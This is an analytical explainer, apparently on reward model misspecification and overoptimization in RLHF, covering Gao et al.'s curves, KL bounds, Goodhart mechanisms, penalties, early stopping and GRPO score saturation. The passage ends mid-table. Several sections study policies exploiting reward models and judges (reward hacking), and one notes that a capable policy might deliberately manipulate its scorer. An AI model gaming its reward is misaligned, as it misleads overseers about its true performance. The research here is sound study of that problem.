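This is a standard result in statistics. *Covariate shift* means that the inputs change while the rule that assigns labels to them stays the same. A model is *well-specified* if some setting of its parameters gives the true rule, and *misspecified* otherwise. Shimodaira showed in 2000 that ordinary fitting still finds the best model under covariate shift if the model is well-specified, but can end up far from it if the model is misspecified, as recounted in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*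 (2023).

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for a broad class of well-specified models, no method using the same data can beat ordinary fitting by more than a constant factor. It also proves that in some misspecified cases ordinary fitting gives the wrong answer however much data there is, while reweighting the data to resemble the new inputs gives the right one.

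Ge and colleagues think the well-specified case is increasingly realistic because modern networks are flexible enough to represent nearly any rule. Ackermann and colleagues, by contrast, assume that the reward model generally cannot represent the true human reward.

There is some evidence that reward models are flexible. A reward model scores an output by taking a weighted sum of its features. Liu and colleagues report 4,096 features for a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters and 8,192 for the 70-billion version, and training normally adjusts the features as well as the weights. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* reviews earlier experiments in which reweighting the data affected neural networks only early in training. The effect faded once the network had separated the positive examples from the negative ones, because a network that fits all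 its data has no errors to trade off between examples.

A larger reward model still gives each output a single number, and human preferences can't always be represented that way. Suppose a third of labelers rank three answers A > B > C, a third rank them B > C > A, and a third rank them C > A > B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can match all three majorities, so the best-fitting scores depend on how often each pair appears in the data.

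Large reward models are probably misspecified, but perhaps only slightly. Even slight misspecification matters if the policy moves far enough, as in the straight-line example, where the scorer is nearly perfect at the start but becomes inaccurate as the policy changes. But for a flexible model, the more serious problem may be a lack of data on the outputs the policy will produce later.

### Thin coverage

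If the scorer in the example includes the $z^2$ term but is fit to 1,000 starting outputs whose labels carry random noise with a standard deviation of 1, the fitted curve is typically off by about 0.04 at $z=0$ and about 1.4 at $z=8$. A hundred times as many labels would make both errors ten times smaller. Both errors approach zero as the number of labels grows, as expected from the theory, but for any given amount of data the error at $z=8$ is about 37 times larger than at $z=0$. The starting policy produces an output beyond $z=4$ only about three times in 100,000, so almost all the information about how the curve bends comes from outputs near the center.

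Ge and colleagues show that in linear regression, if the average input moves a distance $a$, the extra prediction error on the new inputs grows with $a^2$ once the shift is large, and is inversely proportional to the number of labels. Their guarantee requires a minimum number of labels, which for a large shift is roughly the cube of the number of features. With 4,096 features, that would be about 69 billion labels. The requirement may be stricter than necessary, but as it stands, the guarantee does not cover real preference datasets.

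Their result for logistic regression is directly relevant to reward models, because fitting the final weights of a reward model to pairwise choices is a logistic regression on feature differences. They show that the error grows with the square of the shift even when the shift is in a direction that has no effect on the true labels. This happens because training on a finite dataset rarely gives an irrelevant feature a weight of exactly zero. A small accidental weight does little harm while the feature barely varies, but it can dominate the predictions once the feature takes large values.

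Pairwise comparisons identify only score differences, so they can't determine the weight of a feature that never differs within a pair. If every answer in the dataset is in the same language, for example, the comparisons contain no information about how to score a change of language. The reward model will still score an answer in another language, but that score will depend on the model's pretraining and on chance. Unlimited data would eventually include such answers, because a language model gives every possible answer some probability, but a dataset of a few hundred thousand pairs will not include them.

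Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a bound that separates the reward model's error on its own training distribution from the effect of moving away from it:

$$\big|\text{mean score} - \text{mean true reward}\big| \;\le\; C\,\sqrt{L_{\text{train}}}, \qquad C = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\!\left[\left(\frac{p_{\text{policy}}}{p_{\text{train}}}\right)^{2}\right]}.$$

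Both means are taken over the current policy's outputs, and $L_{\text{train}}$ is the mean squared error on the training distribution. The probability of a prompt and output is $p_{\text{policy}}$ under the current policy and $p_{\text{train}}$ in the training data. The coefficient $C$ equals 1 when the two distributions are the same and becomes large when the policy often produces outputs that were rare in the training data.

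If the prompts stay the same, $C$ is at least $e^{K/2}$, where $K$ is the policy's KL divergence from the policy that supplied the training outputs. At 10 nats, $C$ is therefore at least 148. Tang and colleagues let rewards range from 0 to 1, so an error bound above 1 is uninformative. For a reward model with a typical training error of 0.1, the bound reaches 1 at 4.6 nats or sooner. Choosing the best of 1,000 samples produces more divergence than that.

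The actual error can be much smaller than the bound. In the straight-line example at $m=4$, the bound is about 527, but the mean score exceeds the mean true value by only 2. Still, a low training error guarantees only that the error stays within the bound. Tang and colleagues' full result also contains terms for the random error from using a limited number of prompts and sampled outputs. Those terms shrink as the developer generates more of either, but the term above doesn't. To reduce it, the developer needs a reward model that fits its training data better or comparisons of outputs closer to the current policy's.

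### Why training multiplies overrated outputs

If the policy moved in an arbitrary direction, it might or might not reach outputs that the reward model scores wrongly. But the scores themselves determine the direction. The policy that maximizes the reward minus a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ has an exact formula:

$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

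Each output's starting probability is multiplied by the exponential of its score divided by $\beta$, and the results are rescaled to add up to one. If the score is the true reward plus an error, $r = r^* + e$, the multiplier is $\exp(r^*/\beta)\cdot\exp(e/\beta)$. When $\beta$ is 0.1 and two outputs have equal true rewards and starting probabilities, overrating one by half a point makes it about 148 times as likely as the other.

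A longer run has much the same effect as a weaker penalty. Suppose there is no penalty and each update multiplies every output's probability by $e^{\eta r}$, where $\eta$ is a small step size. After $t$ updates the policy follows the formula above with $1/\beta = \eta t$. This is an idealization, because real updates are noisier and a neural network can't adjust every output separately.

For the straight-line scorer, the formula turns $N(0,1)$ into $N(1/\beta,\,1)$. The policies in the table are therefore exactly the ones optimal training would give, with $\beta = 0.5$ for $m=2$, 0.25 for $m=4$ and 0.125 for $m=8$. Their KL divergences from the start are 2, 8 and 32 nats. With no penalty and $m$ growing steadily, the divergence $m^2/2$ grows with the square of the number of steps, as Gao and colleagues observed. If the scorer gave the true value instead, $\beta = 0.125$ would put the policy's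 mean at about 2.7, and a weaker penalty would bring it closer to 4 but never beyond. The policy overshoots because of the scorer's error, which optimization only amplifies.

The formula also implies that, as $1/\beta$ rises, the mean error under the policy changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the error and the score among current outputs. Least squares makes this covariance zero on the outputs used for fitting, so the overrating in the example starts slowly. The covariance is $m/4$ for the policy at $m$, and the gap between mean score and mean true value grows with the square of $m$.

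Individual errors therefore don't have to be harmful. Suppose that, for every prompt, the starting policy's outputs with any given score have an average true reward equal to that score. The formula multiplies the probabilities of equally scored outputs by the same factor, so their errors still cancel, and the mean score equals the mean true reward however small $\beta$ is. Errors are harmful when outputs with very high scores are worse, on average, than their scores indicate, and the developer has the fewest labels for those outputs.

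A single overscored output can be enough to make the reward model inaccurate on the outputs of the optimized policy. As a second example, suppose that every output for some prompt has a true reward of 0.5 and a score of 0.5, except for one that has a true reward of 0 and a score of 1. If the starting policy produces this bad output with a probability of one in a million, the mean squared error is 0.000001, and a dataset with 200,000 sampled answers to the prompt would probably not contain it. The optimal policy produces the bad output 2% of the time with $\beta=0.05$ and 99.8% of the time with $\beta=0.025$. A policy that always produces it reaches the limit of Tang and colleagues' bound, because $C$ is 1,000 and the square root of the mean squared error is 0.001, so their product is 1, which equals the actual error.

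Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) studied this possibility in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They measure a policy by its *regret*, the amount of true reward it loses compared with the best policy. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the paper shows that under distribution shift, a reward model with a small training error can lead to a policy with large regret. In the illustration, nearly every score is exact, but the policy ends up with a true reward near zero when 0.5 is available. This happens because an average over the starting outputs gives almost no weight to the outputs that training will make common.

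Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, analyze how harmful this is in a setting simple enough for proofs. The inputs are vectors of normally distributed numbers, and the true reward depends only on an input's position along one hidden direction. A two-layer network first has to find that direction and then learn how the reward varies along it. Higuchi and colleagues judge the result by the true reward of the policy $\pi_\beta$ that the fitted scores produce.

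They bound the loss of true reward due to an imperfect fit by a product whose main factors are $1/\beta$, a coverage term similar to $C$ and the fitting error. The fitting error is measured on data reweighted so that outputs with high rewards count more, which already gives the reward model an advantage over one fitted to the unweighted starting outputs. Even so, the bound grows quickly as $\beta$ falls. If the true reward has an ordinary rounded peak, halving $\beta$ multiplies the part due to the network's limited size by about 3.4, before counting any change in the coverage term. Keeping the part due to limited data constant would then take about 45 times as many samples.

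Those figures assume the weights come from observed rewards. A version closer to practice takes them from an earlier, imperfect scorer. If that scorer gives its highest scores to a small group of outputs, the new fit concentrates on the same group whether or not those outputs are good. The exponent in the bound then increases with the number of independent directions the network uses. With ten directions, halving $\beta$ can multiply the size-related part of the bound by 64.

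These upper limits on the damage assume Gaussian inputs and a policy that follows the formula exactly, so they don't predict what happens to a language or image model. They explain why the best setting of $\beta$ depends on the quality of the reward model. Lowering $\beta$ concentrates the policy on outputs with higher scores, which is useful while those scores are accurate, but it also magnifies the remaining errors. Higuchi and colleagues therefore derive a range of acceptable $\beta$ values. The range extends lower when the network is larger or has more data, and shrinks when the weights come from an imperfect scorer.

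## How far a policy can be optimized before true quality falls

In the straight-line example, true value peaks when the policy's mean reaches 4, and the whole gain is gone by 8. Gao and colleagues measured where true quality starts to fall for language models, using the gold model and the smaller proxies from the first section. They trained the proxies on 90,000 of the labeled pairs and kept the rest for validation. They then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters using PPO without a KL penalty and, separately, best-of-$n$ sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ answers.

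### Two fitted curves

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, so its square root is the more natural scale. In the straight-line example, $d$ is simply the policy's mean divided by $\sqrt2$. With the starting policy's average gold score set to zero, these formulas fit the curves:

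$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

The coefficient $a$ measures how much true reward each unit of distance adds early on, and $b$ measures how quickly that gain shrinks. Both coefficients differ between the two methods. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the start, because its slope becomes infinite there.

The peaks occur where the derivatives are zero, which means $a - 2bd = 0$ for best-of-$n$ and $a - b\log d - b = 0$ for reinforcement learning.

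| | Best-of-$n$ | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance $d$ at the peak | $a/2b$ | $e^{a/b-1}$ |
| Gold score at the peak | $a^2/4b$ | $b\,e^{a/b-1}$ |
| Distance at which the gain is gone | $a/b$ | $e^{a/b}$ |
| KL divergence there, as a multiple of its value at the peak | 4 | 7.4 |
| Share of the peak gain left at twice the peak's KL divergence | 83% | 92% |

The straight-line example follows the best-of-$n$ formula exactly, with $a=\sqrt2$ and $b=1/4$, so its gain peaks at 8 nats and falls to zero at 32. The last row shows that a developer who stops at twice the ideal KL divergence loses less than a fifth of the peak gain, because the curves are fairly flat near the top.

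Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trying several and keeping the ones that fit, not by deriving them from a theory. The best-of-$n$ formula has stronger support, because they chose it using data up to $n=1{,}000$ and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$. They chose the reinforcement learning formula after seeing the whole curve, and a variant with a finite slope at the start extrapolated much worse.

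The curves are also averages over many prompts. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was an answer about potholes, and the gold score rose to 0.55.

### What moves the peak

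Larger proxies can be optimized further before the gold score falls. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same $a$ for every proxy size, while $b$ fell steadily as the proxy grew, roughly in line with the logarithm of its parameter count. The position of the peak depends exponentially on $a/b$. As an illustration, if $a/b$ is 3, the peak is at 55 nats. Lowering $b$ by 10% moves the peak to 106 nats, although the gold score there is only about a quarter higher. A small error in estimating $b$ early in a run therefore produces a large error in the predicted position of the peak.

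More preference data also raised the gold scores and reduced overoptimization, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did barely better than guessing. Making four passes over 2,000 comparisons instead of one lowered the validation loss only from 0.686 to 0.684 (guessing gives 0.693), while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. Gao and colleagues found no simple formula linking $a$ and $b$ to the amount of data. They found weak evidence that two proxies with the same validation loss are equally robust to best-of-1,000 selection, regardless of model size and amount of data.

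The size of the policy made little difference, although a larger policy might be expected to exploit the proxy's faults sooner. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes, so the result is weak evidence about policies hundreds of times larger.

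PPO needs far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement, but that doesn't make it the worse method. The two methods looked much more alike when the gold score was plotted against the proxy score instead of KL divergence. PPO initially had a larger gap between the two scores but then reached a higher peak gold score.

### How much optimization a dataset can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply the missing formula for data. In their model, every possible answer has its own true reward, drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A prompt makes a share $p$ of all answers relevant. A developer who has $M$ comparisons and allows $K$ nats of KL divergence can then gain at most

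$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The formula combines two limits. The first is that when true rewards are normal, moving the policy $K$ nats from its starting point can't raise their mean by more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, even with perfect knowledge of the rewards. This matches the square-root growth at the start of the measured curves. The second limit comes from the data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to a given prompt, and the policy can at best pick the best of these. The expected maximum of $N$ normal draws is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean, and here $N$ is about $2pM$.

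With 100,000 comparisons and the generous assumption that $p=1$, the data support a KL budget of about 12.2 nats and a gain of at most $4.9\sigma$. Ten times as many comparisons support another 2.3 nats and raise the maximum gain to $5.4\sigma$. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because a smaller budget leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused and a larger one risks overoptimization.

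However, their formula levels off rather than declining. The proxy in their proof scores each answer at its expected reward given the comparisons, so an answer that nobody compared gets an average score and the policy gains nothing by moving toward it. A trained network can wrongly give such an answer a very high score. The decline that Gao and colleagues measured depends on such errors, which the theory leaves out.

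To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest mean gold score that best-of-$N$ selection reached for any $N$. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 80% for a curve in $\sqrt{M}$ and 57% for a straight line in $M$.

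Returns to data diminish quickly, but the exact formula is less certain. A curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0% of the variation, and the difference from the other formula's fit could be chance. With noisy labels, the $\log M$ curve fit the smallest proxy slightly better. The 97–99% fits reported in the abstract are for noise-free labels, and the fits with noisy labels were about 95–96%. The experiment enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so more comparisons always came with more varied prompts.

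Aouad and colleagues' results match those of Gao and colleagues on the early rise and don't contradict the later fall. But Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted samples from a fixed policy instead of training one. A PPO run would need much more KL divergence to get the same gain, so 12 nats is not a stopping point for PPO.

### Why the gold score falls

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues use a 2018 classification by Manheim and Garrabrant to distinguish several ways this can happen, only some of which make the true reward fall.

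The mildest is selection on noise. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normal with mean zero. Among outputs with proxy score $s$, the average true reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z=s] = s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

If the noise varies as much as the true reward, each extra point of score includes half a point of true reward. The true reward rises more slowly than the score but never falls. Under optimal KL-penalized training, the true reward grows in proportion to $d$, which corresponds to $b=0$ with a smaller $a$.

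A misleading correlation has a similar effect. Informative answers tend to be long, so a proxy may learn to reward length. A policy can then raise its score by adding words without adding information.

Gao and colleagues attribute an actual decline in true quality mainly to outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data, as in the straight-line example. They think this problem accounts for most of $b$, and that $b$ is smaller for larger proxies because those models extrapolate better. This is an interpretation of the curves, since they didn't measure how far individual outputs lay from the training data. They add that a capable policy might one day manipulate its scorer deliberately, and warn that their formulas might then fail. Their own models were too weak to do this.

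Noise in the scores can also make true quality fall by itself if the size of the noise depends on quality. This example is adapted from *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024). True quality is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scorer is exact, except that outputs between 0 and 2 standard deviations below average get random errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Scores are therefore right on average at every level of quality. The outputs that score above 1, about a quarter of the total, have a mean true quality of 0.74. Those that score above 4, the top half of one percent, have a mean of −0.4. Outputs with true quality above 4 are so rare that almost all scores above 4 go to below-average outputs with large positive errors. The fall doesn't require the policy to produce anything new, because all of these outputs were present from the start.

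### Rare outputs with enormous scores

Kwa and colleagues also studied what happens when a few outputs have extremely large errors. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential in $t$, and light-tailed otherwise. If the starting policy's true rewards are light-tailed but the errors make its scores heavy-tailed, then for any target score and any KL divergence above zero, there is a policy that reaches the target within that divergence from the starting policy. As the divergence approaches zero, the true reward of such policies approaches a value no higher than the starting policy's.

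A KL penalty strongly discourages extreme outputs only when they are exponentially rare. Suppose the original policy's outputs score above $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, for $t$ above 1. Scores above 10,000 then occur once in a trillion outputs. A new policy that produces them once in a thousand outputs, and leaves the other 99.9% unchanged, raises the mean score by about 15 points with a KL divergence of only 0.02 nats from the original. If the probability were $e^{-t}$ instead, the same increase would require a divergence of at least 12 nats.

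Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true reward and the error are light-tailed and independent of each other, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, meet either set of conditions. The larger model's scores for 16,000 short texts written by a chat model were roughly normally distributed, as were the smaller model's scores for random strings of tokens. The larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous. Since sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, the researchers also searched directly for strings that the larger model overrates. A policy that produced the best of these strings 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats, and its mean score would rise by less than 0.03. These tests suggest light tails, though they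 cover only two reward models and a limited search.

The condition for good outcomes, that errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, probably fails as well, because such errors would have prevented the decline that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues therefore suspect that errors in practice depend on quality. They also allow that OpenAI's models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

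Training may never reach catastrophic policies, even where they exist. A bounded reward rules them out. GRPO also limits the effect of single outliers, because dividing by the group's standard deviation caps any advantage at $\sqrt{G-1}$, or about 3.9 in a group of 16, however large the score.

### Penalties and early stopping

The obvious remedy is to keep the policy close to its starting point, and a small KL divergence gives some protection whatever the scorer's faults. If the starting policy's true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, a policy within $K$ nats of it can't average more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ below the starting average, by the same argument that limits its gain. At half a nat, the drop is at most one standard deviation, which is reassuring, but at 10 nats the limit is 4.5 standard deviations, too large to offer much reassurance.

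Gao and colleagues trained policies with KL penalties of several strengths. They found that the gold score depended only on the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, while the proxy score at a given divergence was higher with a penalty. The penalty made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, so it affected the gold score much as stopping early would. They caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. They also note that PPO's own limit on each update seems to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, though they don't know why.

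In the idealized setting of the previous section, stopping an unpenalized run earlier gives exactly the same policy as training with a stronger penalty. The math run of Huang and colleagues, in which moderate penalties only delayed the decline, is also consistent with this equivalence.

Even with a penalty, therefore, the developer must decide where to stop. In the straight-line example, $\beta=0.25$ stops the policy at the true peak and $\beta=0.125$ stops it where all the gain is lost. Suppose the true value were $z - z^2/16$ instead of $z - z^2/8$. The true peak would then be at $m=8$, and $\beta=0.125$ would be the ideal setting. But the best line for the starting outputs would have the same slope, so training would produce the same policies and the same rising scores, and the developer could not distinguish the two cases from the training logs.

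Early stopping handles this uncertainty better than a penalty does if the developer can measure true quality during the run. The developer can save checkpoints, have people compare their outputs, and go back to the best one. Rough measurements are enough because the curves are flat near the top. Choosing a penalty this way means repeating the whole run for each value of $\beta$. But a penalty keeps restraining the policy between measurements, while an unpenalized policy can move a long way before anyone checks it.

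Later developers have disagreed about whether to keep the penalty. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, observe that it slows training, but warn that dropping it risks reward hacking when the scorer is a reward model or a language-model judge. They propose replacing it with a penalty on the gradient, which is the direction and rate at which a change in the policy's parameters would raise the reward. This is meant to steer training away from sharp peaks, where a small change in the policy would lose much of the reward.

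The reasoning is that similar outputs should have similar true quality. If the proxy gives two nearly identical answers very different scores, at least one score is probably wrong, and a policy on a sharp peak produces many such pairs. In one run by Ackermann and colleagues, a half-billion-parameter model learned grade-school math from a judge's scores. Its gradient grew sharply just as it began to exploit the judge and its true accuracy collapsed, and the gradient penalty prevented both. They report that the gradient penalty outperformed a KL penalty on tasks with reward models, rule-based rewards and judges.

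The proof assumes a normally distributed policy and a measure of distance between outputs, which is hard to define for text. The paper acknowledges that the proof also doesn't cover scores that are wrong over a wide, smooth region. The straight-line scorer has this fault. Its mean score rises at the same rate wherever the policy is, so a gradient penalty on the policy's mean would have no effect.

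### Moving the reference policy

Another option is to keep the penalty but update the reference policy. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024) describes two ways of doing this. A soft update blends a little of the current policy's parameters into the reference at every step, while a hard update replaces the reference with the current policy after a fixed number of steps. *DeepSeek-R1* used hard updates every 400 steps, with a weak penalty of 0.001.

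Resets let the policy learn more, but they also remove the limit on how far it can go. Suppose each stage runs until the policy is optimal for its current reference. After $k$ stages the result is

$$\pi_k(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{k\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

which is the policy that a single stage would give with a penalty of $\beta/k$. In the straight-line example with $\beta=1$, every stage moves the mean by 1 and ends only half a nat from its reference. True value peaks after four stages and is back at its starting level after eight, 32 nats from the original policy. A developer watching the KL penalty would see the same harmless half nat each time.

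Even so, resets worked better in Ackermann and colleagues' experiments than this calculation suggests. On a summarization task, they led to flatter regions where the reward model was more accurate, and to better policies. Ackermann and colleagues attribute this to gradient descent in small noisy steps, which already favors flat regions somewhat. Resets let the policy benefit from that while it continues to move. The calculation leaves this out because it assumes that every stage reaches its exact optimum. It still describes what can happen when a scorer's errors are smooth, or when a run continues for long enough.

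### Whether a cautious start makes things worse

Developers often train a policy on a fixed set of preferences before starting online reinforcement learning. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) does this by learning directly from pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. Its coefficient $\beta$ controls how closely the policy stays to its reference. Surprisingly, *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports that a more conservative start makes the policy more likely to exploit the learned reward later.

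Researchers trained three versions of Qwen3-14B, an open language model, with $\beta$ at 0.31, 1.0 and 2.38. They then trained each version online on grade-school math problems, using the average score of three small reward models as the proxy reward, and tracked the share of correct answers. To measure damage, they divided the proxy reward and the accuracy by their starting values and added up the difference over the periods when the proxy was higher. The totals were 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8 respectively, with the most damage in the version that started out most conservative.

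Caution may not have caused the damage. The penalty during online training was also proportional to $\beta$, so the three runs differed in more than their starting points. Three runs would also fall in the predicted order by chance one time in six, and Sahoo and colleagues report no repeated runs or error margins.

The measure itself may also be at fault. In the least conservative run, the difference fell as low as −3 million. The formula divides by the starting accuracy plus a constant of about 0.0000001, so it gives roughly that value if the first batch had no correct answers and a later one had 36%. I think this is the most likely explanation. If so, almost any correct answers in that run would have kept the difference far below zero, where it doesn't count as damage. We could then learn little about reward hacking from the low total of 31.1.

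The proposed mechanism doesn't fit the measurements well either. Sahoo and colleagues argue that a conservative policy has lower entropy, meaning less varied outputs, and so produces outputs that the reward models score unreliably. But the three policies started online training with nearly equal entropy, between 0.81 and 0.82, and the most conservative policy's entropy rose slightly during training. Its answers were also closer to the reward models' training data than the other policies' answers were. A proof in the appendix shows that entropy rises with $\beta$, the reverse of what the main text claims. The best evidence for the paradox is that the three reward models disagreed more about the conservative policy's answers.

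Staying close to a reference policy protects against scoring errors only if the reward model is accurate on the reference policy's outputs. Here the reward models had learned from general preference data but were scoring math answers, so a policy could stay very close to its reference and still produce outputs that the models scored unreliably.

### Saving the learned reward for the end

In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek's researchers used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because more steps with these rewards could lead to reward hacking. Before that, the policy trained on reasoning tasks with rule-based rewards. The last 400 steps added general requests, which either a helpfulness reward model or a safety reward model scored.

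They set this limit even though they had built the scorers with some care. For the helpfulness model, they had another of their language models, DeepSeek-V3, compare each pair of answers four times, randomizing the order to cancel any position bias. They kept 66,000 pairs with a clear difference and balanced the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers to keep the reward model from favoring long ones. They trained the safety model on answers to 106,000 prompts, with each answer labeled safe or unsafe.

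This schedule amounts to early stopping for one part of the reward. The rule-based part can train the policy for as long as it remains useful, but the policy has only 400 updates in which to exploit errors in the learned part. The stage kept most of the earlier settings, and if those included the batch settings, 400 updates correspond to just 25 rounds of fresh sampling. This limit probably restrained the policy much more than the weak KL penalty did.

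The drawback of introducing the reward models late is that the policy has already trained for 1,300 steps on reasoning, which may have moved its outputs away from the answers that the reward models learned from. A limit on steps also doesn't directly limit how far the policy moves, because the same 400 updates would take it further at a higher learning rate. The right limit therefore has to be found again whenever the policy, the scorers or the training settings change.

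## When scores no longer separate better outputs from worse ones

A learned reward can also stop being useful without being exploited. Suppose every answer to a prompt now scores between 8.9 and 9.1 out of 10 and deserves about 9. The scores are right on average, but they no longer indicate how the policy should change. This is called saturation, and it is easy to miss because GRPO rescales the scores within each group.

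### How scores bunch together

One cause is entropy collapse, in which the policy's outputs become so alike that even a perfect scorer gives them similar scores.

Scores can also stop separating outputs when they reach the top of the scale. A judge that grades from 1 to 10 can't reward an improvement on an answer that already has a 10. Probabilities have the same limit. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to reason about a single answer and then label its quality, and used the probability of the favorable label as the reward. They found that 42% of these probabilities were below 0.1, 46% were above 0.9, and 12% were in between. They think this happens because the written reasoning usually determines the label before the model produces it.

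Finally, the outputs may all meet every criterion. *Save Your Saturated Data* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines reward saturation as when all sampled answers to a prompt get the maximum reward. If each answer passes 99% of the time, a group of eight has only about an 8% chance of containing a failure.

A finer scorer could help if the outputs have reached the top of the scale or met every criterion in the rubric, because one answer may still be much better than another. It would help less if the outputs are alike, since there is little difference in quality left to detect.

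### What group normalization does with nearly equal scores

Suppose a score is the true quality of an output plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of true quality among outputs for one prompt. In a large group, the correlation between the advantages and true quality is

$$\rho = \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2 + 0.1^2}}.$$

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, so the advantages in every group have a standard deviation of 1, whatever $s$ is.

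| True spread $s$ | Correlation with quality | Share of advantage variance that is noise | Typical advantage with division | Typical advantage without division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.995 | 1% | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 10% | 1 | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 50% | 1 | 0.14 |
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 80% | 1 | 0.11 |
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 1 | 0.10 |

At a spread of 0.05, the update is as large as it was at 1.0, but four fifths of the variance in the advantages is noise. For a small update, the gain in mean quality is proportional to $\rho s$, which falls from 0.995 to 0.022. The policy therefore moves as far as before for less than a fortieth of the improvement. Its KL divergence keeps growing, and the size of its updates doesn't show that the improvement has shrunk.

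If the noise is random each time, as it often is with a judge that writes out its reasoning, averaging repeated scores reduces it. At a spread of 0.05, a developer would need to score each output about 17 times to bring the correlation back to 0.9. Random noise also partly cancels out over many updates.

A consistent bias doesn't cancel out. Suppose an image scorer slightly favors strong colors, and this preference alone gives its scores a standard deviation of 0.05. If the standard deviation of true quality is 1.0, the advantages have a correlation of only 0.05 with color strength (ignoring other noise and assuming that color and quality are independent). Once the standard deviation of true quality falls to 0.05, that correlation rises to 0.71, equal to the correlation with quality. The scorer's bias hasn't changed, but every update now pushes toward stronger colors, so the model can learn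 to exploit a bias that was harmless before saturation.

If all the scores are exactly equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. This wastes computing but is usually otherwise harmless. A yes-or-no judge that occasionally makes mistakes can do more damage. Suppose all the answers are good, but the judge wrongly fails 2% of them. About 15% of groups of eight then contain at least one false failure. In a group with exactly one, the rejected answer gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38, just as they would if the failure were real.

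### The "illusory advantage" in image generation

*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in text-to-image training and calls it the *illusory advantage*. Images for the same prompt often look alike, so scorers such as HPSv2 and UnifiedReward give them nearly equal scores. Normalization then enlarges small differences that may reflect only noise or bias.

They treat each score's distance from the group mean as fixed and conclude that the gradient grows in proportion to $1/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's scores. But those distances shrink along with $\sigma$, so the typical advantage stays the same size, as the table above shows, while less of it reflects quality.

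FLUX.1-dev, an open image generator, was trained on 5,000 prompts with eight images per prompt. All eight started from the same random noise, which probably made them more alike. With HPSv2 as the reward, the score kept rising, but image quality collapsed at around step 160 and the colors became heavily oversaturated. With UnifiedReward, the images gradually became unnaturally dark. HPSv2's scores varied less among images for the same prompt, and training with it failed sooner. This fits the explanation that a smaller spread in scores leads to earlier failure, but two scorers with different biases are weak evidence for it.

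Their remedy, Pref-GRPO, has a judge compare every pair of images in the group and rewards each image by the share of its comparisons it wins. To separate the effect of win rates from that of the new judge, they also converted UnifiedReward's ordinary scores into win rates. They tested the results on UniGenBench, their benchmark of 600 prompts, where Gemini 2.5 Pro checks whether each image contains what its prompt specifies.

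| Training reward | UniGenBench | PickScore (not used in training) |
|---|---|---|
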